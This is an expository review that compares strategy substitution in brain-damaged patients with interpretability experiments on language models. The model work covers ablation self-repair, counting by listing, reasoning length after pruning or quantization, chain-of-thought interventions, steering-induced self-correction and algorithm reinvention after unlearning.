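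Memory for the compounds may rely on the perirhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus in the temporal lobe. *A Review of the Neural and Behavioral Consequences for Unitizing* explains that this area is thought to represent single items, which a person can recognize by their familiarity, while the hippocampus binds an item to its context. Fusing two items into one would therefore let the perirhinal cortex handle a task that otherwise needs the hippocampus. D.A.'s score does not show that he relied on this area, but if he did, he could have succeeded without any surviving area taking on a new function.

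### Strategies for predicting the weather

Unitization helped D.A. reach a normal score by unusual means, but in the weather prediction task, patients and healthy people can have similar scores at first because both use the same simple strategies. On each trial, a person sees one, two or three of four cards with geometric patterns, predicts rain or sun, and learns from feedback. Rain follows one card on 80% of its appearances and another on 60%, and sun follows the other two at the same rates. Because the same cards are sometimes followed by different weather, remembering a particular trial is of limited use.

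In 1994, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck reported in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* that amnesic patients learned probabilistic classification tasks at the same rate as healthy people, with both groups improving from 50% correct to about 65%. Researchers took this as evidence for a habit system that does not depend on the hippocampus. But the patients had damage in different places, and they fell behind healthy people with longer training.

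A score can't show how someone is predicting the weather. In a simplified version of the task, only one card appears at a time and all four are equally common. A person who knows what every card means will be right 80% of the time on the two strong cards and 60% on the two weak ones, or 70% overall. A person who says "rain" for the strong rain card and "sun" for everything else will be right 80% of the time on the two strong cards, 40% on the weak rain card and 60% on the weak sun card, or 65% overall. Researchers can instead count how often someone chooses the likelier weather, regardless of the actual outcome. On that measure the two people get 100% and 75%, but someone who knows the two strong cards and guesses on the weak ones will also average 75%.

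Gluck, Shohamy and Myers (2002), in *How do People Solve the "Weather Prediction" Task?*, compared each person's answers for every combination of cards with the answers that particular strategies would produce. One strategy uses all four cards. Another uses only the presence or absence of a single card. In a third, the person learns the four cases in which a card appears alone and guesses on the rest. Most healthy people's answers fitted one of the strategies Gluck and colleagues considered, and many moved from simple strategies to more complex ones.

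Ramona Hopkins and her colleagues (2004) applied this analysis to amnesic patients whose hippocampi had been damaged by a lack of oxygen. These patients did worse than healthy people both early and late in learning, and used complex strategies less often. In *Strategies in probabilistic categorization*, Meeter, Myers and colleagues (2006) reanalyzed the data with 14 possible strategies, fitted to 24 trials at a time to detect when a person switched. The two groups differed little at the start, when some people in each adopted a simple strategy, but they had begun to diverge by about the 40th trial. Healthy people gradually moved to more complex strategies, while the patients fell back to no recognizable strategy as often as they switched to another one. Meeter and colleagues suggest that the patients could not keep track of what they had tried and what feedback they had received.

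The fitted strategies may not be what people were doing. In *Probabilistic categorization*, Meeter, Radics and colleagues (2007) compared strategy analysis with a method that assumes people slowly learn how much weight to give each card, using data from 30 undergraduates who had each completed 200 trials. The two methods predicted the students' next answers about equally well, and nearly always did well on the same students (a correlation of 0.95). The second method was wrong on about 30% of answers. The weights jumped suddenly more often than gradual learning would produce, which favors switches of strategy, but Meeter and colleagues warn that their method of analysis may have created some of the jumps. A patient with "no recognizable strategy" could therefore have been learning the weights slowly or unsteadily.

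The 2007 review also describes an experiment by Foerde and colleagues in which some healthy participants had a second task to distract them. They predicted the weather as well as those who could concentrate, but knew less about the cards when questioned. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, predicted later performance in the people who had concentrated, while activity in the basal ganglia predicted it in the distracted people. Healthy people, like rats in the cross maze, seem to have two ways of doing their task, and a distraction can change which one they use without changing the score. Brain activity that predicts performance need not cause it, but patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the basal ganglia, consistently learn the task more slowly than healthy people.

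## Language models that count directly or by listing

The amnesic patient D.A. and the rats that recovered with long training both learned after the damage, so it is hard to tell what their damaged brains could already do. Researchers who ablate part of a language model avoid this problem by keeping its weights frozen from one question to the next.

The model can then make up for an ablation only through self-repair within a single token or through a chain of thought, in which each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In a chain of thought it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as the banker IH used the column of numbers he had written. If researchers make the model answer immediately, only self-repair is possible.

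### Self-repair while the model computes one token

In each layer of a language model, attention heads and other components add their output to a running total. The model converts the final total into a score for every possible next token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare what a head adds directly to the score of the correct token with how much that score falls when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

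The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the intact model scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. A researcher who ablated only the first three would conclude that they hardly matter, just as one might wrongly infer from a patient's normal score that the task never needed the damaged area. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

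Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating every other head twice, once with the three original heads in place and once without them. Ablating a backup has a much larger effect when the original heads are missing. Ranking the heads by this increase placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking method that used only the intact model. The second bleed in Bartolomeo's patient similarly showed what her reading had come to depend on after the first.

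Self-repair is often less complete than in this example. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. The repair was partial and varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the score of the correct token rose. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to a normalization step that rescales the running total. The total is usually smaller without the ablated head's output, so this step amplifies what is left, and this part of the repair doesn't require another component to take over the head's work.

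Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that component A adds 5 points to the margin of the right answer and component B always subtracts 40% of whatever A adds, leaving the intact model with a margin of 3. Deleting A leaves B nothing to subtract, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 5. B still follows the same rule, although it appears to have made up the other 2 points.

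To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. In each of four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They set the signal in these neurons to a strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The contributions of 68 of 81 later components followed a straight line, a + γλ, with fixed a and γ. A component that switched on only when the signal was lost, by contrast, should have changed little until some threshold. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, meaning that the component opposed the signal.

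The formula also explains how a component can look dormant. If a is 2 and γ is −2, the component contributes nothing in the intact model (2 − 2 × 1) and 2 points once the signal is gone. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the task with names followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence that some self-repair happens because components stop opposing a signal once it is gone. It is weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the main experiments used one true/false task with a single-token answer and tested only components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity.

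A model changes strategy when it goes through different steps, for example by writing out a list instead of giving a total at once. Neither kind of self-repair is a change of strategy in this sense. The backup heads in GPT-2 small help copy the right name, as the original heads did, and the opposing components do what they always do. If a backup head takes on new work, the closest parallel is the takeover that Fischer-Baum and Campana describe, in which another area performs the lost function. If every set of heads counted as a separate route, the word "route" would no longer distinguish whole-word reading from letter-by-letter reading.

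### Two ways to count

Shan, Hu and colleagues compared these two ways of counting in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026). They took passages from essays and inserted between 1 and 20 records, such as a sentence saying that Seoul scored 86 in a city audit. The model had to say how many records the passage contained. It gave only the total in one condition and could first write a chain of thought in the other. In the two models the researchers examined closely, almost every chain of thought contained a recognizable list of the records. Most of the models have a setting that turns such reasoning on or off, so the same weights produced both kinds of answer.

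The table shows the average accuracy of some of the models on passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each figure covers 3,360 questions.

| Model | Total given at once | Reasoning written first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 35.5% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% |
| Nemotron Nano v2-9B | 17.9% | 60.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B (separate models for the two conditions) | 50.1% | 78.1% |

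Writing before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in all 12 models or pairs of models. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of immediate answers fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. A test with only a few records would therefore not have distinguished counting directly from counting by listing, just as an untimed word-reading test does not distinguish whole-word from letter-by-letter reading.

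The two ways of counting also produce different patterns of attention. An attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. When the model has to give the total at once, some heads spread their attention over all the records. Shan and colleagues score each head by multiplying the share of attention that goes to the records by how evenly the head covers them. A head that gives 60% of its attention to ten records scores 0.6 if it divides that attention equally among them, and 0.06 if it gives it all to one.

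When the model lists the records, some heads instead concentrate on the next record just before the model writes it. At three successive steps in one ten-record passage, 92%, 89% and 90% of the attention that a Qwen3-8B head gave to records went to the next one. Listing also makes the total easier to detect in the network's internal state. A simple classifier using the state just before the answer identified the right total for 99% of test passages when Qwen3-8B had reasoned in writing, but for only 67% when it answered at once.

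### How errors add up

A model that lists records can make an error at each one. Shan and colleagues assume that every step fails with the same probability γ, independently of the others, so the chance that all N steps succeed is (1 − γ)^N. With γ = 0.02, this is 0.98^5, or about 90%, for 5 records and 0.98^20, or about 67%, for 20. The same arithmetic applied to the invented ways of deriving 8 × 6. When Nγ is small, (1 − γ)^N is close to 1 − Nγ, but for 20 records this approximation gives 60%, which is noticeably too low.

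For immediate answers, they assume that the model has a noisy estimate of the total, with noise proportional to the number of records, as in models of how people judge numbers. The answer is right if the estimate is within half a unit of the true total. The table compares the two formulas, using γ = 0.02 and an invented noise standard deviation of 0.1 per record.

| Records | Listing | Total given at once |
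|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 68% |
| 10 | 82% | 38% |
| 20 | 67% | 20% |

With these numbers, listing is slightly worse for one record and much better for many. In an extreme case from the experiments, Qwen3-32B had to find one record in 100,000 tokens. It was right 22 times out of 30 when it answered immediately, but only 14 times when it wrote before answering. In 12 of the 16 failures after writing, it had reached its limit of 4,096 written tokens, often because it was repeating itself.

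Shan and colleagues estimated γ by choosing the values that best fitted the final accuracies, so it covers every kind of failure, including running out of tokens. The formula also assumes that errors do not cancel, although a model that skips one record and lists another twice will get the total right. When the researchers left out the results for one number of records and predicted them from the rest, the formula for listing was off by 3.6 percentage points on the median results, compared with 15.2 for the formula for immediate answers. The listing formula was much less accurate for longer passages. When fitted to passages of up to 20,000 tokens, it was off by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B on passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens.

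### Ablating the heads for each way of counting

Shan and colleagues then ablated the heads with the highest scores for each attention pattern in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows the increase in failure rate in percentage points. The figures for immediate answers include only questions that the intact model got right.

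| What the model had to do | Heads ablated | Rise with the chosen heads | Rise with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the total at once, Qwen | 32 | 67.5 | 8.8 |
| Give the total at once, Gemma | 6 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| List the next record, Qwen | 128 | 60 | 10 |
| List the next record, Gemma | 6 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Give the total after listing, Qwen | 128 | 100 | 36.7 |
| Give the total after listing, Gemma | 6 | 100 | 56.7 |

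The chosen heads evidently matter for each way of counting, though the evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The listing figures come from only ten passages per model. The totals after listing are also hard to interpret because ablating random heads did so much harm, probably in part because the heads stayed disabled for every token that followed. For immediate answers, the researchers disabled the heads only at the token where the model gives its total. The rise in failures to list the next record is more convincing, since ablating random heads had little effect on it.

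Two other tasks gave similar results for listing but less clear results for immediate answers. In the first, the models had to name the record at a given position, such as the seventh. In the second, they had to count only the records about cities or only those about flowers. With the chosen listing heads ablated, Qwen3-8B gave the right next record 10.9% of the time in the first task and 16.5% in the second, compared with 98.1% and 91.3% with random heads ablated. Ablating the heads for immediate answers did not consistently reduce accuracy more than ablating random heads, but the intact models got only 13% to 29% of these answers right, so accuracy had little room to fall.

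Listing in Qwen3-8B also withstood considerable damage. With up to 64 of the chosen heads ablated, the model still found the next record in at least nine of ten passages, but at 64 it got every total wrong. After smaller ablations, some of the remaining heads in later layers attended more to the next record. This resembles self-repair, but Shan and colleagues did not test whether the extra attention helped the model find the next record.

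### Erasing the records or the list

Once a model has written its list, it could take the total from the list or go back to the passage. To find out which, Shan and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed and, for 100 passages per model, erased the model's internal representations of either the records in the passage or the reasoning itself.

| What they erased | Correct totals, Qwen3-8B | Correct totals, Gemma-4-E4B |
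|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 70% |
| The records in the passage | 97% | 70% |
| The written reasoning | 1% | 15% |

The models took the total from what they had written. They still needed the passage to write the list, so the experiment concerns only the last step. The result was less clear-cut when the researchers turned off the reasoning mode and told the models to write a list without numbers. Erasing the records then reduced Qwen's correct totals from 100 to 91 and Gemma's from 79 to 62, while erasing the list reduced them to 12 and 30. The models relied mostly on the list but also used the passage to some extent.

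A researcher who reads only the list will miss part of how the model tracks its progress. In another experiment, Shan and colleagues used lists without numbers and copied the internal state at one listed item onto the item before it. For example, they gave a model that had listed three records the state from the fourth. If the state tracks progress, the model should skip the fourth record and write the fifth. Qwen did this in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers copied in the model's own state. The copied state contains information about the record as well as the count, so the experiment does not isolate a counter.

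### Why this is not yet strategy substitution

Giving the total at once resembles whole-word reading, because the model processes many items together. Listing resembles letter-by-letter reading, because the model handles the items one at a time. Each extra letter mainly adds to the reader's time, and each extra item adds to the text the model writes. But letter-by-letter reading is a poor replacement for whole-word reading, whereas listing is usually the better way for these models to count, so long written reasoning is not a sign of damage.

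Shan and colleagues controlled how each intact model counted by switching written reasoning on or off. This resembles the experiments in which Rayner and Johnson let healthy people see only one letter at a time. Those experiments showed that people can read serially, and Shan and colleagues show that a model can count by listing. Neither result shows that damage to the usual route would make a reader or a model switch to the other one.

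The decisive experiment, which Shan and colleagues did not run, would disable the heads used for immediate counting and then let the model list the records. It could use passages of one to five records, for which Qwen3-8B immediately gave the right total in 87 of 100 cases. Ablating the 32 chosen heads should reduce that to fewer than 30. The same heads would then stay disabled at every token while the model was allowed to write. If accuracy returned to about 90% and the model had listed the records, listing would have replaced immediate counting. Someone who scored only the final answers would wrongly conclude that the 32 heads play no part in counting.

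To show that the damage caused the switch, the researcher would also have to leave the model free to answer immediately. If the researcher tells the model to list, or if it always lists when it can, the ablation has not changed its strategy. The researcher could measure how often the model lists before and after the ablation. To complete the comparison, the researcher would disable the listing heads and ask for an immediate total. If each ablation harmed only one way of counting, the result would be a double dissociation within a single model whose abilities before the damage were known.

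A model can switch only to a counting method it learned in training. Shan and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch to count characters, one on examples that listed the characters before the total and one on examples that gave only the total. The network that learned to list reached 95% accuracy, while the other stayed at about 21%. The two networks had the same design but developed different attention patterns. Ablating heads in the second network would not make it list, because it never learned to. The large models had learned to list, and a plain instruction was enough to make them do it. When the researchers turned the reasoning mode off and asked for a list, Qwen3-8B listed every record correctly and gave the right total for 297 of 300 passages.

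### Heads that both ways of answering need

Listing can replace immediate counting only if it does not depend on the damaged attention heads. Monsieur C. could not name letters by sight, so he had also lost the usual way of reading letter by letter. Damage to a model might likewise remove both its usual method and the substitute.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, August 2026) provides some evidence that this happens. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 simple arithmetic word problems. To find the heads that matter for written reasoning, they recorded each head's output while the model reasoned and copied it into runs where the model answered immediately. They selected the heads whose output moved the immediate answers closest to those the model gave after reasoning, then ablated them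 together. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 32.

| Task | Intact model | Selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem with written steps | 21 | 0 | 12 |
| Word problem answered at once | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Bare calculation, such as 14 + 312 | 11 | 3 | 11 |

The selected heads mattered for answers with and without written steps. However, when the models answered word problems immediately, ablating random heads did almost as much harm as ablating the selected ones; the difference was one problem. The bare calculations are better evidence that both kinds of answer rely on some of the same heads, because ablating random heads did not affect them. One would also expect some overlap because Dura and colleagues looked for heads that could influence an immediate answer.

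Dura and colleagues also selected heads by how the model responded when they inserted random signals. Ablating these heads harmed the bare calculations and the immediate answers about as much as ablating the heads selected for reasoning, so some of the heads may be ones that the model needs for almost anything. Its errors also suggest this. The damaged model sometimes failed to write the phrase that introduces its answer, or mixed in material from the example problem in the prompt. A score of 0 out of 32 could partly reflect such failures, and does not prove that the model had lost the ability to work through the steps.

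The counting study contains a more specific sign of overlap, which Shan and colleagues do not discuss. Head 5 in layer 30 of Gemma-4-E4B is among the six heads they ablated to disrupt immediate counting, and it ranks first among those they ablated to disrupt listing. With that head alone disabled during listing, Gemma got the next record right in only one of ten passages and the total right in only one of ten. If researchers disabled Gemma's heads for immediate counting and then let it write out a list, it would probably fail at that too. Qwen3-8B is a better candidate for the missing experiment because it could still find the next record after losing 64 of its listing heads.

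## Whether damaged language models reason their way back to the answer

The counting study left open whether a model that loses its heads for immediate counting would fall back on listing, because Shan and colleagues did not let the damaged model write. Other researchers have let damaged or disturbed models write, but most wanted to make reasoning models more efficient or easier to control, so their experiments only partly test for strategy substitution. As with patients, substitution requires that the model switch to a second route because the first one fails, and that it regain some of its accuracy.

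### Damage spread through the whole network

If researchers ablate a component they have already located, a drop in performance is evidence about that component. Pruning and quantization, two common ways to reduce the computing resources a trained model needs, cause more diffuse damage. Pruning deletes some of the weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes nearly all of them slightly inaccurate. Both usually affect every layer, much as a disease might thin the whole cortex. If written reasoning restored such a model's accuracy, that would show that reasoning can compensate for a general weakness, but not where any function is located.

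Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, removed 20% of a model's 7.6 billion main weights. They kept all the attention heads and cut only neurons that process one token at a time, removing 4,338 of the 18,944 in each layer. They then gave the model three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition problems) and AIME (a difficult American exam). Afterwards they trained the pruned model to reach its answers in fewer tokens. The table shows the accuracy and average chain-of-thought length at each stage.

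| Test | Intact model | Pruned model | Pruned model trained to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6%, 386 tokens | 85.7%, 799 tokens | 81.9%, 277 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.9%, 3,274 tokens | 89.8%, 3,780 tokens | 90.1%, 2,636 tokens |
| AIME, 2024 and 2025 | 49.5%, 13,550 tokens | 35.5%, 16,909 tokens | 39.6%, 13,808 tokens |

The GSM8K result looks like substitution. The pruned model wrote twice as much and lost only 1.9 points, much as DY scored almost normally on the Benton test by taking four times as long. Finished answers alone grew from 380 to 751 tokens, so answers that ran out of space do not explain the doubling. But on AIME, the model wrote 25% more and still lost 14 points. About a fifth of its AIME answers hit the 32,768-token limit before finishing, 13 points more than before pruning.

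Jing and colleagues also sorted the MATH-500 problems by how much reasoning they normally take. Pruning lengthened the reasoning by 20% on the half that normally take the least, where accuracy did not fall, and by 16% on the fifth that take the most, where accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The extra reasoning might have prevented errors on the easier problems but been too little for the harder ones, or the model might have solved the easier problems without it.

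Quantization can lengthen reasoning much more. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, compressed five reasoning models from 16 bits per weight to as few as three. In the smallest model, one method of 3-bit compression cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0%, while the average chain of thought grew 4.5 times. The table shows how that method affected all five models on the same test. The last column shows the results when the researchers also made words such as "wait" and "but" less likely.

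| Model | 16 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits, hesitation words penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 85.6%, 5,200 tokens | 47.0%, 23,400 tokens | 61.2%, 12,900 tokens |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 93.2%, 3,900 tokens | 91.2%, 4,800 tokens | 90.2%, 4,000 tokens |
| Llama, 8 billion | 89.0%, 4,600 tokens | 80.4%, 5,400 tokens | 77.6%, 4,700 tokens |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 94.6%, 3,700 tokens | 93.0%, 4,300 tokens | 94.2%, 3,900 tokens |
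| QwQ, 32 billion | 97.2%, 4,500 tokens | 96.0%, 4,600 tokens | 96.6%, 4,200 tokens |

The larger models tolerated the compression well, and their reasoning lengthened much less. Across 28 combinations of model and compression method, those that lost the most accuracy also tended to produce the longest reasoning (a rank correlation of −0.73). This correlation does not establish that longer reasoning fails to help. Severe damage could reduce accuracy and also increase the need for compensation, just as the most impaired patients may be both the slowest and the least accurate even if working slowly helps them.

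### Longer reasoning as a symptom

Better evidence comes from what the damaged model wrote. Lotfi and colleagues sorted the smallest model's wrong answers on MATH-500, using another language model that agreed with human annotators more than 95% of the time. In some of these errors, the model had reached the right answer but went on to question it or start over, and ended with a wrong answer or none. This happened in 19 of 72 errors before compression and in 139 of 265, or 52%, after 3-bit compression.

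If the model had stopped as soon as it reached the right answer, it would have scored 75% instead of 47%. That is still well below its original 86%, so compression also damaged its ability to solve the problems. But much of the extra reasoning came after the model had already reached the right answer, so it could not have been restoring lost performance. Coslett and Saffran similarly suggested that in pure alexia, spelling out a word can interfere with a surviving ability to recognize it whole.

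To find out where the extra reasoning starts, Lotfi and colleagues fed identical text to the compressed and the intact model and compared the probabilities they gave to each possible next token. The two models differed most where the compressed one wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and least where it wrote mathematical symbols. The difference also tended to be larger where the intact model was less sure what to write next (a correlation of 0.92).

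This may happen because the same error changes a close choice more than a clear one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores "so" 0.1 higher than "wait", which gives them probabilities of 52% and 48%. If compression shifts the difference by 0.5 in favor of "wait", the probabilities become 40% and 60%. But if the model had scored one symbol 8 points above another, the same shift would only lower its probability from 99.97% to 99.94%. An error too small to affect a calculation can therefore make the model more likely to write "wait" and recheck the result. Lotfi and colleagues offer this as an intuition about one kind of failure, not as a full explanation of what compression does.

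They then subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 hesitation words at every step, much like the experiments that blocked a cue D.F. might have used. If the hesitation were part of a substitute strategy, suppressing it should hurt the damaged model more than the intact one. In the smallest model, it instead helped the damaged version more, raising accuracy on MATH-500 by 14 points after 3-bit compression and by only 0.2 points without compression. Averaged over six kinds of compression and five tests, the penalty shortened that model's reasoning by 12% to 23%, depending on the penalty's strength, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Penalizing 50 random words had almost no effect. Penalizing the tokens on which the damaged and intact models agreed most made the reasoning up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points.

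The result is less clear for two of the larger models. On MATH-500, the penalty lowered the accuracy of the compressed 7-billion-weight Qwen model by 1 point and of the compressed Llama model by 2.8 points, but it raised the accuracy of their intact versions by 1 and 2 points. This is what we would expect if some of the extra reasoning were compensating for damage. But the differences amount to 5 to 14 questions out of 500, and over all five tests the penalty slightly raised the accuracy of both compressed models. Lotfi and colleagues also report the best of several penalty strengths for each model, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen a strength in advance.

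Training the pruned model to write shorter reasoning gave a similar result. On MATH-500, it removed 30% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, and the model ended up writing less than it had before pruning, so the extra tokens were not necessary for its score. On GSM8K, the same training lowered the pruned model's accuracy by 3.8 points, but it also lowered the intact model's by 3.0 points, so the drop is weak evidence that the longer reasoning had helped. This training changed the weights, and some of the examples came from the intact model, so the pruned model may have relearned part of what it had lost. The penalty on hesitation words left the compressed weights unchanged, which makes it the cleaner test of whether the extra text was useful.

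Longer reasoning after diffuse damage is therefore better explained, at least in the smallest model, as a symptom of the damage than as a remedy. These experiments do not rule out substitution, because the models wrote a chain of thought before the damage too. To test whether written reasoning replaces a damaged route, researchers would also have to make the models answer without reasoning first, both before and after compression. If those immediate answers got much worse while the reasoned ones stayed about the same, reasoning would be making up for the loss, even if the models also wrote more than they needed.

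### When hesitation does help

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the written reasoning of nine models without changing their weights. They started with 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved. They cut each chain of thought at one of five points, altered it in one of seven ways and had the same model continue eight times. Some alterations were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others inserted random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact or the beginning of reasoning about something else. A model passed if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer.

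Most models passed almost every time, but the smallest did noticeably worse. The researchers also had models continue reasoning that a different model had started. When the altered text came from the smallest model, the smallest model passed on 65% of the problems, while QwQ-32B passed on 97%. When the text came from QwQ-32B, the smallest model still passed on only 67%. Recovery depended much more on the model that continued than on the text it was given.

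The correct answers came after longer reasoning. Inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's chain of thought 167% longer and the smallest model's 665% longer, not counting the inserted text. Inserting a false fact made them 18% and 66% longer, respectively.

After most alterations, the models expressed doubt more often than usual for about five sentences. When the researchers had another model paraphrase all the reasoning so far, the paraphrase removed most expressions of doubt, and the continuation contained few as well. Most models then wrote much shorter chains of thought, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. In an experiment with logic problems, adding the word "wait" after each alteration raised the pass rate by 20.5 points when reasoning about an unrelated topic had interrupted the model early on, but by about 3 points or less for the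 other alterations made at the same point.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lotfi and colleagues, whose models often improved when they hesitated less. All five of those models are among the nine that von Recum and colleagues tested, so the choice of models cannot explain the conflict. The results probably differ because of whether there is a mistake to find. The tampered text usually contains one, so looking back helps the model find it. In the compressed models, small errors in the weights make hesitation more likely even after correct reasoning, and looking back can then lead the model away from the right answer. How often a damaged model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of whether it is compensating.

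Recovery from a false fact also differs from strategy substitution. The model's method of solving the problem is undamaged, and it keeps using that method. Its written text has become unreliable, and it corrects the text the same way it wrote it.

### Models that correct themselves under interference

Researchers can also disturb a model while it writes through activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to its internal state at every token to push it toward a topic. Like the current in SV's temporal lobe, steering interferes with processing without destroying anything. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote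 that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability. Another model scored the relevance of the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75.

Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The rate depends on the strength of the steering, since weak steering has little effect and strong steering produces gibberish. The rate also excludes answers that drifted back to the topic without an explicit restart.

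McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a steered model's own off-topic text could prompt it to correct itself, without the model having to detect the disturbance in its internal state. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers in which the model had corrected itself, and gave them to the unsteered model as the beginning of its own answer. The unsteered model corrected itself 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, but only about 50% of the steered model's did. The off-topic text was enough to prompt corrections, and steering made them less frequent and less likely to improve the answer. Michael Gazzaniga's split-brain patient similarly changed his answer after hearing himself name the wrong color.

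The researchers also tested why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself, even though the steering continued. They scored 447 steered continuations in each of three conditions. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text therefore explains about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because the continuations in the correction condition came from answers that had already improved after a correction, while the other two conditions had no such filter.

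Part of this study, unlike the pruning work, tested components that the researchers had located. They compared the model's internal state when answers matched their questions with its state when the answers belonged to other questions, and found 26 features that differed. Switching these features off lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features that were equally active did not lower it. This suggests that the 26 features contribute to self-correction, but most corrections still occurred without them. Some may have come from features that the search missed, and the model could still use the off-topic text as a cue to correct itself.

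Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but a restart was no more likely to improve the answer. A model can evidently learn to announce corrections without getting better at making them. Even a successful correction here does not replace a lost ability, because the model could answer these questions well without steering, and under steering it returned to its ordinary way of answering them.

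### Recovery without written reasoning

Models can also recover from a damaged question without writing anything first. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions for five models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They also trained small networks from scratch to continue number sequences, using only undamaged ones, then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. Both kinds of model still gave many right answers, though accuracy fell steadily as the corruption increased.

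To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran a model on a corrupted input and replaced its internal state at selected positions with the state from the clean input. In the first layer of a ten-layer network, replacing the state at a corrupted position changed the score of the right answer about 20 times as much as replacing it at an uncorrupted one. By the third or fourth layer, replacing the state at uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect was at the position where the network gives its answer.

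Ablating half or even all of the attention heads in a single layer left the network's accuracy on corrupted sequences almost unchanged. Garg and Beck conclude that the recovery does not depend on any one group of heads. However, they averaged their results over the ablated layers, which can hide one layer that matters a great deal. The network may also have had little to restore, since a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 57, 10, 12 can be continued by ignoring the 57. If the network does this, it is applying its usual method to the intact part of the input, which is closer to spared function than to substitution.

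### Rebuilding an algorithm after unlearning

The closest parallel to patients who lost arithmetic facts is a model that no longer recalls a method and has to work it out. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to create such a model by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. For each of 20 well-known algorithms, they rewarded a model for giving readable answers that revealed nothing about that algorithm. They then gave it programming problems that required the algorithm, with time limits that ruled out slower methods. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt, a copy of the model commented on its solution. It had 128 tries per algorithm.

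Of the three models, all but Qwen3-4B-Instruct write a long chain of thought before answering. The table compares each model with its own performance before unlearning.

| Model | Solved before unlearning | Solved after | Solved after, with step-by-step instructions | Algorithms solved at least once, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 72.5% | 19, then 10 |
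| Gemma-4-12B, thinking | 80.3% | 35.2% | 73.2% | 20, then 11 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 46.6% | 17, then 6 |

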